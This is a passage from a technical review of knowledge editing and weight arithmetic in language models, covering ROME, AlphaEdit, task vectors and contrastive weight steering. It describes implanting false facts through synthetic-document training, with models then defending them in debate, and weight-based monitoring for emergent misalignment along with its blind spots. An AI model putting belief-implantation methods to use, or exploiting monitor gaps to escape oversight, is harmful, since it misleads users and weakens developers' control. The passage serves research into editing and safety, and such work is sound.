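This rank-one update takes the dot product of each input with C⁻¹k and adds L, scaled by that product, to the output. Meng and colleagues estimate C once, from Wikipedia text, and reuse it for every edit.

A small example shows the effect of the matrix C. The hand-made 2×2 edit in the first section was meant to change only the output for (1,0), but it also changed the output for (1,1). Suppose the sample of ordinary text contains each of these inputs once. Then C has rows (2,1) and (1,1), and its inverse has rows (1,−1) and (−1,2). With W equal to the identity, k = (1,0) and v = (1,1), the formula gives C⁻¹k = (1,−1) and L = (0,1). Both rows of W′ are therefore (1,0), and W′ still maps (1,1) to itself.

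| Input | Before | Hand-made edit | ROME edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), the target | (1,0) | (1,1) | (1,1) |
| (1,1), in the sample | (1,1) | (1,2) | (1,1) |
| (0,1), not in the sample | (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,0) |

ROME now leaves (1,1) unchanged, but it wipes out (0,1), which wasn't in the sample. A large sample of Wikipedia covers far more directions, but the formula still protects inputs according to how common they are in the sample, regardless of what they mean.

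The formula also covers less of the translation from concept to weights than it seems to. It turns two vectors into a weight change, but one of them, v, has to be found from the word "Paris" by a trial-and-error search through the rest of the network, and nobody can tell by inspecting v that it represents Paris.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, to test the method. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. For nearby subjects, such as other buildings that really are in Seattle, the old object should remain more probable. The table gives percentages for GPT-2 XL.

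| Method | New fact preferred | Also when reworded | Nearby subjects correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Edits made with the other methods failed to carry over to rewordings, changed facts about neighbouring subjects, or both. ROME's edits could also affect longer passages. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text in which Curie collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, an error the unedited model had also made.

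ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing what the model writes after "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change what it writes after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". The second prompt needs a separate edit, although a person would treat both as the same fact. Meng and colleagues offered ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them.

### MEMIT, MEND and AlphaEdit

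MEMIT, a follow-up to ROME by most of the same researchers, edits many facts at once. It spreads the update over several layers, which according to Hase and colleagues is its only difference from ROME when editing a single fact.

MEND uses a second network, trained to convert the gradient for a new fact (the change that one step of ordinary fine-tuning would make) into a better weight change. The method does not use tracing or keys.

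AlphaEdit keeps the key-value view but adds a stricter safeguard. If the columns of K₀ are the keys to protect, it allows only changes Δ for which ΔK₀ = 0, so the edited matrix returns exactly the old values for those keys. In the small example, protecting (1,1) leaves only updates that detect (1,−1), the direction ROME found. Real keys point in almost every direction, so protecting them perfectly would rule out every edit. AlphaEdit therefore does not protect the directions in which the keys hardly vary.

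### Whether the location matters

Meng and colleagues also used editing to check their tracing results. They tried ROME at many layers and tokens. The edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, close to where the traces had peaked. They took this as evidence that the model stores facts there.

That comparison used averages over many facts, so Hase and colleagues tested whether it also holds for individual facts. If it does, and the trace for the Space Needle peaks at layer 5 while the trace for Marseille peaks at layer 17, the best layer to edit should differ too. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers. They also made a ROME edit at each of those layers and measured how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest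 possible rise.

Tracing results and editing success were essentially unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. Many facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing methods could still rewrite them in layers 4 to 9.

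ROME's consistently high scores may partly explain this result. It averaged above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those experiments the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 per cent. Even erasure, where location might be most expected to matter, showed no useful link. Tracing helped most in an artificial task that closely imitates it, in which the editor trains the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

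Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the inference itself in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that make up its attention layers). Earlier work had used probes to pick the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a steering vector at those heads. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that steering 16 random heads had much less effect. On its own, this result looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

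They then replaced the steering vectors with the best edits they could find, training a rank-one update for each set of heads to make the model favor truthful answers while acting only through those heads. At the chosen heads, this worked about as well as training the attention output matrices of the whole model, and it often worked just as well at the random heads. They also tried 24 single heads picked at random. Five of these were each enough on their own, though none of the five had done well in the probe test. The chosen heads had done better earlier because the editing method was weak and happened to suit them.

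There are several arguments in defence of localisation. Hase and colleagues themselves argue that tracing shows where information about a fact is present while the model runs, which can be correct even if another layer is a better place to intervene. Tracing also helped identify which token to edit, since ROME does work best at the last token of the subject. Wang and Veitch found that the chosen heads kept a small advantage when the model only had to rank fixed answers instead of writing its own, so those heads may have more to do with the information stored in the model than with the text it generates.

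Meng and colleagues had already offered another reply in the ROME paper, where they conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If they are right, a successful edit at layer 6 doesn't conflict with a trace that peaks at layer 17. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. This view preserves the traces as evidence of where a fact is stored, but it gives up the idea that a successful edit reveals the location.

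### The old fact under the new one

If an edit can work in a layer that didn't supply the fact, the original fact may survive elsewhere in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They made thousands of separate ROME edits, then trained a single mask to restore the old answer whichever fact had been edited. The mask is a list of positions in the edited matrix to set to zero. If it also works on facts that weren't used to train it, it can't contain the answers itself.

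Across ROME and MEMIT and three models, the masks removed between 4.5 and 15.3 per cent of the weights in one edited layer and reversed 68 to 82 per cent of unseen edits. Before masking, the edited models almost never preferred the old answer. Setting a weight to zero deletes its original value along with the edit, so the model evidently didn't need those original values to recall the fact.

Holmov and colleagues also describe how the edits override other signals. In GPT-2 XL, ROME makes the edited layer's push towards the answer about 35 times as strong as normal. Attention in later layers then picks up this signal at the expense of everything else, while the later MLP layers change little. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. Most edits clearly depend on this mechanism, but calling it necessary, as the researchers do,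 is too strong if more than a third of edits still succeed without those weights.

A rank-one update adds a multiple of the same vector to every row of the matrix, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to find the layer that ROME edited. One can also identify from the edited matrix which relation the editor changed. This is a limited way of reading an edit's meaning from the weights, and it depends on knowing that the editor used ROME.

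### Consequences, free answers and many edits

RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests whether editing one fact in a model also changes its answers about related facts. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, for instance, should also change the model's answers about the tower's time zone and the language on its signs. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the benchmark with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

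| Question after the edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Yes |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes, because Prince founded it |
| Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes, because it is Prince's full name |
| Who is Prince's mother? | No |

According to *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), the benchmark also covers facts that follow logically from the edit and checks that the model keeps other correct answers to the edited question. For example, after an edit about one of Prince's siblings, the model should still be able to name the others.

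Knowledge-editing methods still do badly when models write out their answers. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) tested several methods this way on the same subjects. On Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, ROME scored 0.15, AlphaEdit 0.17 and WISE, which puts new facts in a side memory, 0.14. Retrieval scored highest, at 0.44. It looks up the new fact and puts it in the prompt without editing the weights.

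The work on masks suggests this may happen because the edit overrides the old fact only when the model reads "Space Needle", so a question that refers to the tower indirectly still retrieves the old information. Holmov and colleagues propose this explanation, and it fits their results, but their experiments used direct questions, not chained ones.

Even on direct questions, edited models do worse than the early scores suggest. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual tests help the model in two ways. The first is teacher forcing, where the tester supplies part of the correct answer. If the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the tester supplies "Wilhelm" and checks whether the model continues with "Conrad", even if the model would have started with another name. The tester also cuts the model's answer off at the length of the correct one, so a model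 that writes "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" gets full marks when the target is "April 1st".

Yang and colleagues edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions, then let the models answer freely and had another language model grade the results. Six editing methods averaged 38.5 per cent on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96 per cent on the usual tests. One of the largest causes of the gap was that the usual tests cut off the model's output. In a controlled comparison on Llama-3-8b, ROME's score fell from 95.4 to 47.8 per cent when the model could generate text until it stopped on its own. Sometimes the extra text only repeated the correct name, which is less serious than contradicting it, but the score counts both as errors.

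Edits also interfere with one another. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2 per cent of the edited questions correctly. A simple form of fine-tuning reached 40.5 per cent but damaged most of the unrelated answers. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, though no method exceeded 30 per cent on a batch of 1,000 edits.

More recent results are mixed. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with three methods and tracked the models' general ability on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. AlphaEdit lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 62.75 to 27.5 per cent. MEMIT left the same model at 60.5 per cent but reduced Mistral-7B to chance. In all these runs the standard measure of edit success stayed at 100 per cent. Anand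 estimated C for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from a smaller text sample than usual, which may have worsened the damage, but the measure failed to detect that damage, whatever its cause.

The paper's title refers to a less visible kind of harm. Anand asked the models about unedited facts and added a passage that either agreed with or contradicted the model's memory. Editing with a carefully tuned low-rank adapter left the MMLU score unchanged but made the model much worse at separating reliable passages from unreliable ones. When the model had to answer from retrieved documents, some of them outdated or misleading, its accuracy fell from 59.2 to 47.1 per cent. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no effect on this ability. The adapter also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

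MEMIT had a similar side effect, and Anand tried to find out which of the five edited layers caused it. Applying the change to any one layer alone did almost nothing, while removing any one layer's change undid about half of the harm. Examining each layer's change on its own would therefore have missed the problem.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compare three ways of giving a model a false fact: prompting it persuasively, editing it with AlphaEdit, and training it on synthetic documents. These documents are articles, textbook pages and reports that another model writes as if the fact were true. They measure what they call belief depth by whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it as true in its activations.

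Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than most editing studies use. Some were plausible news items and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. A change like that raises further questions, such as whether a year would still last as long. To settle these in advance, they wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which each fact is true. They then generated about 40,000 documents from each description and mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages.

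One of the facts was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Models were tested on whether they used this fact when writing code for a smart oven, giving safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and roughly estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at a given heat. Models given the prompt or trained on the documents generally gave answers consistent with 450°F, but models edited with AlphaEdit rarely did.

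When the researchers told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles, the prompted models mostly reverted to the true fact. The document-trained models kept to the implanted fact in most cases, and some tried to persuade a second model of it in a debate. The exceptions were the absurd facts. A model trained on documents describing gravity as an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

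The activations gave more mixed results. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones classed most of the facts implanted by prompt or by documents as true, and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe to find any direction separating implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. It detected most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones implanted by document training. The probe may have detected the wording of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief in the model, since those documents use words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

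The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which was designed for single statements such as "The capital of France is Rome". Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into short claims. The vector for the end of a long subject phrase also carries information about the rest of the sentence, which makes the key less specific to the subject. But giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim didn't help.

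In a side experiment, they repeated the document training with a rank-one adapter, so that the change to each matrix had the same form as a ROME edit. After one pass through the documents the beliefs were much weaker than with the usual rank of 64, but after ten passes they were strong. Low rank therefore does not explain why ROME's edits are shallow. A more likely cause is that ROME searches for a value that produces one answer to one prompt, whereas document training pushes the model towards consistent answers in thousands of contexts. With the number of documents held fixed, using more varied documents made the models much better at applying a fact indirectly but hardly affected their answers to direct questions.

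Training on synthetic documents also has a specificity problem. Without precautions, the models mentioned the implanted subject in conversations that had little to do with it. Mixing web pages into the training data and marking the synthetic documents with a special tag reduced this but didn't eliminate it.

### From facts to concepts

A concept is harder to edit than a fact because it has many instances. If an edit changes the definition of "publisher", the model's answers about which companies are publishers should change too. ConceptEdit, a 2024 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, tests this by replacing definitions and then checking the model's answers about instances. The editing methods of the time could change a definition to some extent, but they often distorted the model's stored facts about the instances.

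Other researchers have tried to remove concepts altogether. For the ConceptVectors benchmark (2024), Hong and colleagues looked for individual value vectors in MLP layers that promote words about a single subject. They found that training a model to forget the subject mostly stopped it from using these vectors but left them almost unchanged, while damaging the vectors directly removed the knowledge. However, a value vector usually mixes several concepts, so deleting it to remove one harms the others. PISCES (Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 2025) splits the vectors into simpler features and removes only those that belong to the concept.

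Habits of behaviour are even less like single facts. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied models that ask needless questions. When told to send the draft addressed to Sam, the models often ask which draft the user means, even though only one is addressed to Sam. In five model families, the study found a direction in the activations that controls whether the model asks or acts. Shifting the activation along this direction, at one layer and one token, turned 72 to 100 per cent of the needless questions in new examples into correct actions. Shifting it along random directions changed at most one case in 74.

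Causal evidence for a location is seldom this strong, so these models are a fair test of whether knowing the location helps with a lasting edit. Zavattari and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter only in the layers they had identified, and compared it with ordinary training on the same corrections. In three repetitions on Qwen2.5-3B, the local edit met every criterion they had set beforehand, while ordinary training also disrupted the model's legitimate questions. Ordinary training worked better in three other families, and in the fifth the result varied from run to run. The rule they had written down for predicting which models would suit a local edit failed, as did a revised version, and they decided against fitting a third.

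A successful edit shows that changing certain weights is enough to change an answer. To argue that the model held the concept there, an experimenter also has to show that edits made equally well elsewhere fail. Wang and Veitch ran this test for truthfulness, and the edits elsewhere succeeded. Removing a concept can provide better evidence than overwriting it, if the concept stays gone when experimenters ask about it in another way or search for a mask that restores it. Even a removal that passes these tests identifies weights the model needs, some of which may only pass the information on. If several layers each hold enough to answer "Seattle", deleting any one of them will leave the answer unchanged and wrongly suggest that the fact was somewhere else.

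## Experiments that turn a trait or a task into a weight change

To edit a fact, an experimenter picks a layer and computes a new value for one key. Nobody knows how to do this for a skill such as reading traffic signs or a trait such as flattery, which may depend on weights all over the network. A simple alternative is to fine-tune a model on examples of the skill or trait, subtract the old weights from the new ones, and name the difference after what the examples showed. The experimenter can then add this difference to other models, reverse it, or combine it with other such differences.

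### Adding and subtracting fine-tuned models

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called such a difference a task vector. If θ is the list of starting weights and θₜ the list after fine-tuning on task t, then

τₜ = θₜ − θ,

and the edited model has the weights θ + λτₜ. The number λ sets the strength. With λ = 1 the result is the fine-tuned model again, and a negative λ moves the weights the opposite way. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by trying several values on held-out data. (These weight task vectors are not the activation task vectors that a prompt produces.)

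They tested subtraction on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, using eight tasks such as recognising car models, textures and handwritten digits. They wanted the model to forget one task but still classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the largest version.

| Change to the starting model | Task to forget | ImageNet |
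|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Subtract the task vector | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Add a random vector of the same size | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Train the model to get the task wrong | 3.9 | 16.3 |

The random vector lowers ImageNet accuracy as much as the task vectors do, but reduces accuracy on the target tasks by only four points. The forgetting therefore depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its size.

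Adding task vectors also worked. On average, a model with two added kept 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2 per cent. The gains for text were much smaller. Ilharco and colleagues tried adding task vectors from 427 published models to their own fine-tuned versions of T5, a language model. Picking the best one for each of four tasks raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6.

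Analogies come closest to treating weight changes as concepts. To recognise sketches of lions without any such sketches to train on, one can compute

τ(sketched lion) = τ(sketched dog) + τ(photographed lion) − τ(photographed dog).

Across four groups of images like these, the method raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as collecting and labelling a hundred examples would. A similar sum transferred sentiment classification from Amazon reviews to Yelp reviews. A mid-sized T5 trained on labelled Amazon reviews scored 92.3 per cent on Yelp, the sum raised this to 93.0, and training on labelled Yelp reviews gave 93.4. The sum worked better with one strength for the vector from labelled reviews and another for the two vectors from unlabelled reviews than with a single strength for all three.

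### When two changes interfere

A network with only two weights is enough to see why addition works for small changes and can fail for large ones. Let the output be b·a·x, with a and b both starting at 1. Training on task A raises a, and training on task B raises b. For the input x = 1, the outputs are:

| Size of each change | After A | After B | Both, if the effects simply add | Both, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
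| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, and suggested that this is why they combine with so little interference. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats near-perpendicularity as a critical assumption. The two vectors in the example are exactly perpendicular in both rows, but the size of the changes also matters because the weights multiply each other.

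*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested whether task vectors work only because the changes are small enough to treat the network as linear. Replacing CLIP with a linear approximation lowered its accuracy after task vectors were added, so the network's non-linear part contributes to the result. But the linear versions kept a larger share of their single-task accuracy when several vectors were combined, and they were better at forgetting.

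In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) trained language-model adapters for tasks such as coding, mathematics and answering safely, then added them in pairs. They measured interference by comparing the combined model's next-word probabilities with those it would have if the effects simply added (the comparison in the last two columns of the table). They expressed the mismatch as a percentage of the model's total movement away from its starting point. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, coding and safety interfered about six percentage points more than coding and mathematics on prompts about code, but there was no difference on mathematics prompts. A claim that two task vectors interfere is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

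Random vectors barely interfered with the coding vectors (0.1 to 0.5 per cent). Two vectors from separate training runs on coding interfered most, at 9.3 per cent, although Zhu and colleagues had predicted very little interference. Part of that interference may arise because adding two similar vectors moves the weights about twice as far in one direction. Angles between vectors and other summaries of the weights did not predict which new pairs would interfere. The kind of task predicted interference better, and all eight comparisons that Zhu and colleagues predicted in advance came out as expected.

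The wording around a prompt also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues put the same code prompts into the template used in training, the gap between the two pairs fell from 6.9 points to 0.3. In a chat template that the adapters had not been trained on, the gap was 12.5 points. A developer who tests a combined model only in its training format could easily miss the interference.

Ilharco and colleagues combined only models that had the same starting weights. Vectors from different starting models have little in common, as expected, since units can be in any order. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) measured the cosine between adapters, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine's average magnitude was 0.001 for different starting models, and only 0.424 for the same task and starting model with a different random seed. A task such as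 recognizing traffic signs therefore has no single vector, and a name given to the vector from one training run may not describe everything in it.

### A trait minus its opposite

Suppose the shop's chatbot agrees with customers who are wrong about the returns policy. The shop could fine-tune a copy to be even more agreeable and subtract the resulting task vector, but that vector would also contain everything else the copy learned, such as the topics and layout of the examples. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, remove some of this by training a second copy to do the opposite. Writing θ₊ and θ₋ for the weights of the two copies, the contrastive vector is

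w = (θ₊ − θ) − (θ₋ − θ) = θ₊ − θ₋.

Adding λw to a model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Suppose one weight controls agreement and another controls answer length. If training changes them by (3, 2) in the agreeable copy and by (−1, 2) in the blunt copy, then the difference is w = (4, 0), because the shared change in length cancels. If the blunt examples are shorter, so that the blunt copy changes by (−1, 0), then w = (4, 2), and adding w also makes answers longer.

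Fierro and Roger produce the examples by giving a model a hidden instruction to show the trait, or its opposite, and recording its answers to simple questions. They delete the instruction before training, so each copy learns to behave that way without it. Both copies use low-rank adapters.

They compared weight steering with ordinary fine-tuning and with persona vectors, a form of activation steering that uses a similar contrast between activations. On sycophancy tests unlike the training examples, activation steering was surprisingly weak. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of the model's answers as well as their tone. They also trained a model on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always suggested the right answer, then tested it on problems where the suggestion was always wrong. Weight steering was again better at undoing the tendency to agree.

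The results do not show that weight steering has a clear advantage over ordinary training. One experiment aimed to keep a model able to decline inappropriate requests after training on school mathematics had taught it to answer everything. Mixing examples of declining into the mathematics training generalized surprisingly well. Weight steering also worked, but activation steering based on the same examples did not.

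One possible reason for the difference is that a fixed steering vector acts like a bias, while an adapter's contribution depends on the input. Fierro and Roger suggest that weight steering works at all because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the effects are roughly linear, as in the top row of the two-weight example.

Evidence on side effects is thinner. When steered models reasoned before answering a multiple-choice question, activation steering produced more mismatches between the reasoning and the final answer than weight steering did. But Fierro and Roger checked for lost abilities only with narrow multiple-choice tests, which would not detect, for example, a chatbot that had got worse at writing apologies. The goal of an informal replication in the comments on their post was to make a model give less weight to authority in moral judgements. On a score that rewards changing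 only the target, weight steering scored slightly higher than a carefully written prompt and higher than five other methods, but lower than eight methods that act on activations.

A developer can also use a contrastive vector w to monitor training, by subtracting the starting weights from the current ones and calculating the cosine between that difference and w. A rising cosine suggests that the model is acquiring the trait. Fierro and Roger tested this on models trained on narrow datasets, some of which are known to make a model misbehave more generally. With a few exceptions, they could use the cosine to identify the models trained on the datasets that cause misbehavior, without having to find a prompt that triggered it.

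This is a limited form of reading, because the developer has to choose the trait beforehand and gets only a single number. Fierro and Roger doubt that anyone could act on that number alone. The method would also miss behaviour that a model reasons its way to during use, since training may not have strengthened any matching trait in the weights.

### Directions fitted to 65,000 image models

With only two fine-tuned models, the vector includes any accidental difference between them. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (Dravid et al., 2024) used about 65,000 models. Each was a copy of the same image generator, fine-tuned on pictures of one synthetic person so that it could draw that person in any scene. Each model's adapter had rank one and contained about 100,000 numbers.

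Every synthetic person was based on a photograph with yes/no labels for features such as a beard or narrow eyes. Dravid and colleagues compressed the adapters to the 1,000 directions in which they varied most, then fitted a linear classifier to predict a label, such as "beard", from the compressed weights. Kim and colleagues found concept activation vectors the same way, except that each of their data points was the activations for one picture instead of a whole model. Moving a model's weights perpendicular to the classifier's boundary gives the person a beard in every picture the model generates.

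When the edit narrowed a person's eyes, a face-recognition program measured an average similarity of 0.72 between the person before and after, compared with 0.52 for asking for narrow eyes in the prompt and 0.53 for Concept Sliders, a method that trains an adapter from contrasting descriptions. Several edits could be combined with little damage to the person's identity. Dravid and colleagues also produced model weights for a person from a single photograph by searching only within the compressed space. The resulting model had a similarity score of 0.64, compared with 0.43 for ordinary fine-tuning on one photograph and 0.69 for fine-tuning on several.

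The labels still caused trouble. The people with beards in the data are men, so the "male" and "beard" directions overlapped, and editing one also tended to change the other. The overlap shrank as the number of models grew, presumably because a larger collection contains more exceptions. People with rare combinations of features remained hard to represent.

Researchers seldom have a collection like these 65,000 adapters for language models. The adapters share the same starting weights, layers and training procedure, and each has a different subject with a list of labels. The labels are also easier to check, since a beard is visible in a picture, whereas sycophancy may appear only when a user is wrong about something. Dravid and colleagues did find usable directions with just 120 models of dog breeds and 197 of car types, but those adapters were equally uniform. *W2T* (2026) confirms that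 the weights of face adapters contain information about the labelled features, since a network given only the weights can distinguish several of them.

### Concepts on demand

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests how well different methods can produce any concept a person names. It takes 500 short concept descriptions, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", from a list of sparse-autoencoder features. For each one, a language model writes example texts with the concept, and Gemma 2, the Google model under test, supplies ordinary answers without it. Each method then has to detect the concept in new texts and make Gemma 2 include it in answers to unrelated instructions.

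A judge model gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so a method gains nothing by making the model only repeat "Golden Gate Bridge". In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is perfect.

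| Method | What it changes | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The input | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | All weights | – | 0.676 |
| Low-rank adapter | A few weight matrices | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along a direction trained for both tests | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Activations | 0.695 | 0.165 |
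| Linear probe | Activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe detects concepts almost as well as any other method in the table but is the worst at producing them. Basu and colleagues found a similar gap in their hospital cases, and here it holds on average over hundreds of everyday concepts. Stronger steering doesn't close the gap, because it always made the models worse at following the instruction. Weight changes did much better than most steering vectors, but a prompt did better still. Wu and colleagues did not test contrastive weight steering, as their adapters learned only from examples containing the concept.

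Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the sparse autoencoders did badly because a language model had labelled their features poorly. They relabelled the features by matching them to the tags that people put on posts in Stack Exchange forums. For example, a feature that fires mainly on posts tagged "baseball" gets that label. Steering with these features came close to the adapter's score, but not to prompting's. The comparison favours the features somewhat, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested the 50 best matches from each forum, whereas AxBench uses concepts chosen in advance. They show that some features do what their labels say, but a user who wants a particular concept may not find a feature for it.

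### Steering vectors as edits to single components

A steering vector acts on the whole residual stream, even if only a few parts of the network produce the trait. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use the vector to decide which parts to edit. For an attention head or MLP unit with output matrix W, and a steering vector v of length 1, the weight change is

ΔW = λ v kᵀ, where k is Wᵀv scaled to length 1.

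The edit can change the component's output only along v. Since k·x is proportional to v·(Wx), the edit acts most strongly on inputs for which the output along v was already large. Removing a direction by projection uses the same two vectors, but Sun and colleagues choose a separate λ for each component. They calculate the cosine g between v and the component's average output, set λ to zero if g is near zero, and otherwise increase λ with g. With a threshold of 0.2 and a divisor of 0.5, components with g = 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 get λ = 0.6, −0.2 and 0, so the edit strengthens the first, weakens the second and leaves the third unchanged.

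At equal performance on unrelated tasks, this method beat the best activation steering by 9.8 per cent on preferring true answers and by 12.2 per cent on shortening a model's reasoning. The truthfulness edits were mostly in a few attention heads, while the edits for shorter reasoning were spread over MLP units in many layers. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence of where the model encodes each behaviour. However, Wang and Veitch could often edit truthfulness just as well through randomly chosen heads, which is a reason for caution about that interpretation.

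*WAQS* (2026) also builds steering into the weights. It uses a quadratic probe, so the best adjustment depends on the input, but a fixed matrix and bias can still apply it.

### What else the contrast contains

All these methods take a vector's label from the data used to produce it, so a "sycophancy" vector reflects the difference between text labeled sycophantic and text labeled blunt. If one set also has longer answers, the vector will include length, as in the (4, 2) example. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that concept classifiers often score well while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

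*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models decided whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The models' successes on contradictions were almost all cases where they answered "contradiction", and their failures were cases where they answered "entailment". A vector computed from these successes and failures therefore mostly captured a preference for one word. Adding one such vector reduced accuracy on sentences that did follow to 44.2 per cent. Possible remedies include balancing the answers in the success and failure sets, removing the directions that favour particular answer words, and adding examples with the labels swapped.

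In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how much a known confound harms steering. For ten AxBench concepts, they built training sets in which about 90 per cent of the examples came from one topic. The resulting steering vector pointed largely towards the topic (a cosine of 0.849), and its score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, but they could do this only because they had planted the confound themselves.

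Their own method doesn't require anyone to identify the confound in advance. It compares examples of many concepts and keeps only the directions in which the target concept's activations vary more than the other concepts' do. On the skewed data, it scored 0.543, and its vector retained almost no topic information (0.071). On the full set of concepts with Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.84, against 0.48 for a plain difference in means and 1.03 for prompting. The method relies on the confound also appearing in the other concepts' examples. If exclamation marks appear only in the sycophantic answers, the method can't separate them from sycophancy.

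Some traits are hard to separate even with balanced data. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports that the directions for honesty, helpfulness and similar traits tend to point the same way, so a vector labelled "honesty" may well make a model more helpful too.

A useful control for a weight change is a second training run that differs from the first only in the trait. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared training on code with security flaws and training on sound code. Both moved the model about equally along one direction, so that direction can't be specific to the flaws. With a low-rank adapter, only the flawed code moved the model further along the direction for the trait under study. Full fine-tuning on the same code moved it the opposite way, so a label checked on adapters may not hold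 for other kinds of training.

Another check is to name the vector again without the contrast data. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), a judge model compares answers with and without steering and names the main concept that steering added. It repeats this for other prompts to see whether the names agree. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gets a name from the weights alone. Its "weight lens" measures how far the adapter's changes to the matrices that write to the residual stream point along the direction for each of 12,688 English words. In each of 30 models that had picked up one of six traits from another model's output, the right word ranked at or near the top. The method assumes that a model that acquires a trait becomes more likely to produce the trait's name, so it may not work for a habit such as answering at length.

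## Translators trained on pairs of descriptions and weight changes

The weight lens compares an adapter with one English word at a time, using a formula that researchers chose in advance. Researchers can also train a network to learn the translation from examples. To make each example, they train a chosen behaviour into a model and store the resulting weight change with a description. After thousands of repetitions, they have enough pairs to train the network either to describe weight changes or to generate them from descriptions.

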